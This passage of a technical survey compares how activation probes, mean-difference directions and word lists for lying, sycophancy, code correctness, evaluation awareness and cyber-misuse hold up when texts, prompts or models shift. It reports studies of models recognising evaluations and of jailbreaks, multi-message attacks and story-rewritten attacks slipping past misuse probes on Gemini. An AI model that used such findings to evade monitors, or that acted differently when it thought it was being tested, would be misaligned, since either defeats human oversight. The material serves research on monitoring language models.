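A difference in means and a trained probe can both learn shortcuts from labelled texts, and the earlier example with exclamation marks showed why a probe may lose more accuracy when a shortcut disappears. A word list can't learn these shortcuts because it uses no labelled texts, and U-Space's lists remained useful across four benchmarks. But a word list fails when a new setting expresses the concept in other words or uses the listed words for another purpose. For example, a list that includes "test" may give a high evaluation score to a conversation about blood tests.

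### Shifted scores and recalibration

The two-dimensional example from earlier sections shows how a shift can affect two methods differently. The difference in means scores a text at (x, y) as 2x + y, and the Fisher discriminant scores it as 0.5x + 4y. With either method, texts without the property average 0 and texts with it average 5, so a natural threshold is 2.5. Suppose a new format adds 1 to one coordinate of every text:

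| Texts without the property that score above 2.5 | Difference in means | Fisher discriminant |
|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 27% | 13% |
| First coordinate rises by 1 | 45% | 19% |
| Second coordinate rises by 1 | 35% | 75% |

The AUROC is 0.81 for the difference in means and 0.94 for the Fisher discriminant in every row, so it doesn't reflect these false alarms. The Fisher discriminant performs worst when the second coordinate shifts, because that coordinate was stable in training and so received a large weight.

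Subtracting the average score of the new texts corrects the shift without any labels, but only if the property is as common as before. Suppose texts with the property score 5 on average and texts without it score 0. If half the texts have the property, the overall average is 2.5, which is also the threshold. If the share drops to 1 percent, the average falls to 0.05, and a threshold there would flag about half of the texts without the property. A safer method is to collect some new texts that clearly lack the property, measure how far their average has moved, and move the threshold by the same amount. Shifting the scores or the threshold doesn't help if the new setting changes how the texts rank by score.

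### Different kinds of lie

Truth probes can transfer well across topics and still miss some kinds of lie. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) created true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and moral judgements. They trained logistic probes on each kind separately, using activations from Llama-3.3-70B. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind it was trained on and also worked well on the other four. For instance, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

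The same probes had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on two new datasets. For the first, the researchers asked the model multiple-choice science and mathematics questions, then asked again after an introduction from a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. They counted it as a lie when the model switched to the expert's answer. The honest comparison used the same question and introduction, but the expert preferred the model's original answer.

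When a model defers to a physics professor, its belief may have changed, so some of these "lies" may be sincere. Ying and colleagues partly address this by keeping only questions that the model had first answered with high confidence or, in a second version, correctly. The results were similar. But a model can abandon even a correct answer for an expert's opinion without being dishonest, so the low AUROC may partly reflect how they defined a lie.

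The definition matters even more in the second dataset, where the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so the researchers labelled the true ones as lies. With these labels, a perfect detector of factual truth would have an AUROC of 0 and a perfect detector of broken expectations would have one of 1, so a result near 0.55 matches neither. In the reverse test, a probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary facts, as expected if it had partly learned factual truth with the sign reversed.

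Further training of the language model can also weaken a score. Probes trained on the factual statements detected the sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama models. In the chat versions, it was 0.59 for the smaller model and 0.62 for the larger. A developer who updates a model should therefore retest its probes, even if the texts they monitor stay the same.

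To explain which probes transfer, Ying and colleagues compared pairs of probes using

w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

where w_A and w_B are the two probes' weights and Σ is the covariance of the test activations. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts. It can differ greatly from the cosine similarity of the weights. Suppose the weights are (1, 10) and (1, −10), and the activations have a variance of 100 in the first coordinate and 0.01 in the second. The cosine similarity is −0.98, which makes the probes look like opposites. But the second coordinate hardly varies, so their scores have a correlation of 0.98.

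Across pairs of datasets, this correlation accounted for 98 percent of the variance in how well a probe transferred, compared with 56 percent for cosine similarity. Some of this agreement is expected, since a probe whose scores closely follow those of an accurate probe must also be accurate. The calculation also requires a probe trained on the new dataset, so researchers can use it to explain a failure but not to predict one before labelling new texts.

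A single probe trained on all the datasets together had a high AUROC on each one, about as high as those of the separate probes. A single direction can therefore work for all these kinds of lie, even though training on one kind doesn't find it, which is a good reason to use varied training data. But the combined probe was trained on examples of every kind it was tested on, so the result doesn't show that it would detect a new kind.

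In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), researchers found the main axes along which a model's activations vary when it plays different roles, then trained probes for deception and sycophancy using only positions along those axes. These probes generalized better across datasets than probes trained on the full activations, possibly because a few broad axes capture fewer details specific to any one dataset.

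### Negation and rewording

A new dataset isn't always necessary to find a problem, because rewording a statement can already expose an inconsistent score. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, tested 16 models with pairs of safe and harmful statements. One pair was "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead". Their probe, Contrast-Consistent Search, needs no labels. It reads each statement followed by "Yes" and again followed by "No", and finds weights that minimise

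(p_yes − (1 − p_no))² + min(p_yes, p_no)²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second pushes one of them towards 0. This method is not one of the three compared here, but the consistency test works for any score that can be converted to a probability.

For each pair, Sadiekh and colleagues calculate a contradiction index:

p(safe, yes) × p(harmful, yes) + p(safe, no) × p(harmful, no)

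If the four probabilities are 0.92, 0.11, 0.08 and 0.89, in the order of the formula, the index is 0.17. If the probe instead assigns both statements high "yes" probabilities (0.85 and 0.88) and low "no" probabilities (0.15 and 0.12), the index is 0.77. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has an index of 0.5.

A second measure, polar consistency, compares the probability of "yes" to one statement with the probability of "no" to the other, and is close to zero when the two match. It is also zero for a probe that gives every answer a probability of 0.5, so the contradiction index is needed to tell such a probe from a consistent one.

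In one dataset, the two statements in a pair differed by the word "not". Another also included freer rewordings. In the first, "not" appeared in 53 percent of the harmful statements and 48 percent of the safe ones, so the word alone was almost useless for telling them apart. In a control dataset, the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt".

In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the contradiction index differed by an average of 0.073 between the first two datasets, but by 0.322 between the versions with "not" and "ttt". For the same comparisons, polar consistency differed by 0.030 and 0.274, respectively. The probes evidently responded to the meaning of "not" and not just to an extra token.

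Although these probes were consistent, most were not accurate. Across the two main datasets, they separated harmful from safe statements with at least 75 percent accuracy in only 28 percent of the larger models' layers and 1.6 percent of the smaller models' layers.

### New programs and new prompts

The code-correctness study by Ribeiro and colleagues separates the effect of new training data from the effect of new prompts. They tried 576 combinations of model, benchmark, training source, prompt, token position and method, with the difference in means and the first principal component as the two methods. Guessing picks the correct program from the four candidates 25 percent of the time. The averages for the difference in means were:

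| Programs used to build the direction | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Other tasks from the same benchmark | 56.7% | 52.8% |
| MBPP+, a different benchmark | 35.2% | 44.4% |
| Tasks written by a language model | 21.5% | 42.6% |

With poorly chosen training programs, the method did no better than guessing on BigCodeBench. The source of the training programs accounted for 75 percent of the variance in accuracy on that benchmark, but only 18 percent on HumanEval. Testing transfer only on HumanEval would therefore have made the method seem fairly robust.

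Accuracy also depended on the prompt. In one set-up on BigCodeBench, Ribeiro and colleagues built directions from prompts that told the model to consider how correct the code was. Depending on the model, the directions were 63 to 69 percent accurate when the test prompts gave the same instruction, and 37 to 55 percent accurate when the test prompts contained only the task and the program.

The best place to read the score also differed between benchmarks. With plain prompts, averaging over the response gave 71 to 77 percent on BigCodeBench, against 48 to 54 percent for the last token. On HumanEval, the last token was better, at 65 to 75 percent against 50 to 64 percent. Settings chosen on one benchmark could therefore be among the worse ones on another.

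Only some kinds of variety in the training pairs helped. The direction built from correct programs and copies with a single inserted bug had succeeded on 19.6 percent of BigCodeBench tasks. When the researchers added versions of the buggy programs in which a language model had changed the variable names and structure but kept the fault, accuracy was 19.0 percent. Independently written failures probably work better because they contain the same kinds of mistakes as the candidates.

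Part of the loss came from using the layer that best separated a program from its buggy copy, which was not the best layer for ranking independent attempts. Choosing the layer with other BigCodeBench tasks raised accuracy from 19.6 to 32.9 percent. This fix needs only enough labelled examples from the new setting to choose a layer, not to build a new direction.

### All three methods on evaluation awareness

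Donnelly and colleagues made the most direct comparison of word lists, differences in means and trained probes under changed conditions. They retrained Qwen3.5-27B to signal when it recognised an evaluation. They first trained it on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that add a section sign (§) to an answer whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. They then trained it on edited reasoning that left out any discussion of evaluations or the marker.

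The marker labels each prompt, but the label is narrower than "evaluation". The model printed it on 99.7 percent of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on 5.0 percent of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety benchmark. The marker tended to appear on prompts where the original model's output had described the question as test-like (a rank correlation of 0.42), but not where it had mentioned the user's intention to test the model (−0.09). Telling the model that it was in an evaluation raised the rate on HarmBench to 94.3 percent, and telling it that it was not lowered the rate to below 1 percent on all 14 benchmarks in that comparison.

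All the scores came from the original model, before retraining. Four of the ten directions were differences in means between prompts that state the setting, such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator" and "You are talking to a real user". The other six came from comparing reasoning in which the original model mentioned being tested with reasoning in which it didn't. Three of these were differences in means and three were trained classifiers.

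The 22 word-list scores used the log of the total probability that the Jacobian lens gave to evaluation words. Some scores used this quantity alone, some subtracted the same quantity for unrelated words such as "bicycle", and others subtracted it for deployment words such as "customer". The longest list of evaluation words included "exam", "benchmark", "graded" and "placeholder".

The researchers read the scores at 11 positions and tested them on four benchmarks where the marker was neither too rare nor too common. Just before the model began its reasoning, the AUROCs for predicting the marker were:

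| Benchmark | 16 pairs of contrasting prompts | Labelled reasoning, difference in means | Published word list | Longest word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.477 | 0.794 | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.931 | 0.850 | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with test cues) | 0.494 | 0.512 | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers (edited harmful tasks) | 0.443 | 0.527 | 0.446 | 0.516 |
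| Median | 0.485 | 0.661 | 0.531 | 0.717 |

The other three directions from contrasting prompts had medians between 0.445 and 0.555. All four were below chance on WildChat. Their prompts state outright whether the model is being evaluated, but the retrained model has to infer this from the form of a question, so the directions may detect a different concept.

The trained classifiers did worse than the differences in means from the same reasoning in two of three comparisons. The classifier's median was 0.635, against 0.661 for the difference in means, for mentions of any kind of testing, and 0.477 against 0.642 for mentions of test-like questions alone. The classifier did better for mentions of the user's intention, with a median of 0.542 against 0.519.

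The longest word list has the highest median, but this is weak evidence that word lists are more robust, because Donnelly and colleagues used the same four benchmarks to identify it as the best of 22 readouts and this position as the best of 11. The published list, which other researchers had chosen earlier, had a median of only 0.531. Its two words, "fictional" and "simulation", suit an artificial scenario better than an exam question. Fixing a list in advance avoids selecting one that happens to score well on the test data, but the list may still not suit a new setting.

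The best direction from labelled reasoning was also chosen from several, and its median is within the range of chance. As a baseline, the researchers scored the prompts with 12 neutral directions, choosing layers in the same way. The 95th percentile of their scores was 0.692. The longest word list scored slightly higher, but the baseline doesn't account for picking the best of 22 word-list scores.

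An incidental difference in wording also inflated the results on BBH. Its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and the opening word alone predicts the marker with an AUROC of 0.973. When the researchers read the scores at the start of the prompt, the difference in means from labelled reasoning had an AUROC of 0.979 and the published word list had an AUROC of 0.022. Both separated the two openings almost perfectly, with opposite signs, so neither result reflects recognition of evaluations. The AUROC of the direction from 16 prompt pairs fell from 0.931 just before the reasoning to 0.427 at its first token. Without BBH, the medians in the table would be 0.477, 0.527, 0.519 and 0.657.

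Adding a single sentence to the system prompt to tell the model that the interaction was an evaluation also lowered the scores' AUROC on WildChat, from 0.821 to 0.663 for the longest word list and from 0.794 to 0.583 for the difference in means.

Retraining may have moved the concept away from the original directions, but a steering test suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Although the direction from 16 prompt pairs couldn't predict the marker on WildChat, pushing the retrained model's activations along it raised the marker rate there from 14.8 to 37.5 percent. Pushing them the opposite way lowered the rate to 0.9 percent.

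Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reliably detects unspoken evaluation awareness. They consider this an easy test because the model relies on conspicuous cues and prints a marker. But they studied only one retrained model, and training it differently might change which score does best.

### Misuse probes for Gemini

A company that uses a probe on real traffic has to deal with several of these changes at once. Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their work informed the probes that Google now uses on Gemini. The researchers tested their probes on very long prompts, conversations that turn malicious over several messages, known jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards), and attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

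| | Short attacks missed | Multi-message attacks missed | Jailbreaks missed | Attacks in stories missed | False alarms on harmless security conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 14% | 63% | 70% | 48% | 8% |
| Same probe, maximum of a moving average | 11% | 5% | 3% | 14% | 75% |
| Selected probe | 9% | 26% | 2% | 42% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash asked to judge | 9% | 14% | 9% | 21% | 20% |

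The first two rows use the same weights and differ only in pooling and threshold. The second version misses few attacks but flags three-quarters of the harmless conversations about security, which makes it hard to use. The selected probe, which applies attention within short windows, is a better compromise but still misses two in five attacks in stories. The training data included multi-message attacks but not jailbreaks or stories, so unfamiliar data can't be the only cause of the errors. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the monitor.

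The researchers chose each threshold on different kinds of text from those in the final test. For example, they set one using ordinary requests unrelated to coding, then tested it on ordinary requests about coding. A threshold set this way is less likely to suit only one source of text. They also counted a false alarm ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare. A user who weighs these errors differently would need a different threshold.

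Combining the probe with a language model worked better than using either alone. The probe classified the clear cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classified those with intermediate scores. Sending about 8 percent of the requests to Flash gave a lower overall error than sending all of them, at a small fraction of the cost, though these error rates were very uncertain. The combination can't catch an attack that the probe confidently scores as harmless, because Flash never receives it.

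Averaging several scores is similarly limited when their errors are correlated. If two scores' errors have equal variance and correlation ρ, the error of their average has (1 + ρ)/2 times that variance. Averaging therefore halves the variance when the errors are independent, but lowers it by only 5 percent when the correlation is 0.9. Two probes that learned the same shortcut will make highly correlated errors, so an ensemble should combine scores built from different data or by different methods.

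### Removing noise from a direction

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, try to remove noise from activations before computing a concept direction. They pass each activation through a sparse autoencoder and keep the k features whose average values differ most between texts with and without the concept. They set the other features to zero, reconstruct the activation, and then compute a difference in means or train a probe on the reconstructed activations.

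They tested this on six concepts, including refusal and sycophancy, by steering Llama-3.1-8B on 50 prompts for each. The success rate is the increase in the share of answers that show the intended behaviour. The averages over the six concepts are:

| | Original | k = 1,000 | k = 2,000 | k = 5,000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 19.7% | 23.3% | 21.7% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
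| Linear probe | 17.3% | 13.7% | 14.0% | 16.3% | 12.3% |

Zhao and colleagues report that denoising usually helps, but for each concept they compare the original direction with the best denoised direction from the four values of k. With any single value of k, the probe did worse on average than without denoising, and the difference in means improved by at most 3.6 percentage points. These changes are small, since one prompt accounts for 2 percentage points on each concept. The experiment also measures steering, and a direction that steers better doesn't necessarily detect better.

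For the difference in means, it is possible to work out what the method removes. Averaging and reconstruction are both linear once the features are fixed, so the new direction is

Σ (ā₊ⱼ − ā₋ⱼ)dⱼ

summed over the k chosen features, plus any difference that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Here ā₊ⱼ and ā₋ⱼ are the average values of feature j in the two sets, and dⱼ is the feature's direction. Denoising therefore drops the features that differ least between the sets, which removes many small accidental differences. A strong shortcut, such as exclamation marks in most of the happy texts and few of the sad ones, has a large difference and stays in.
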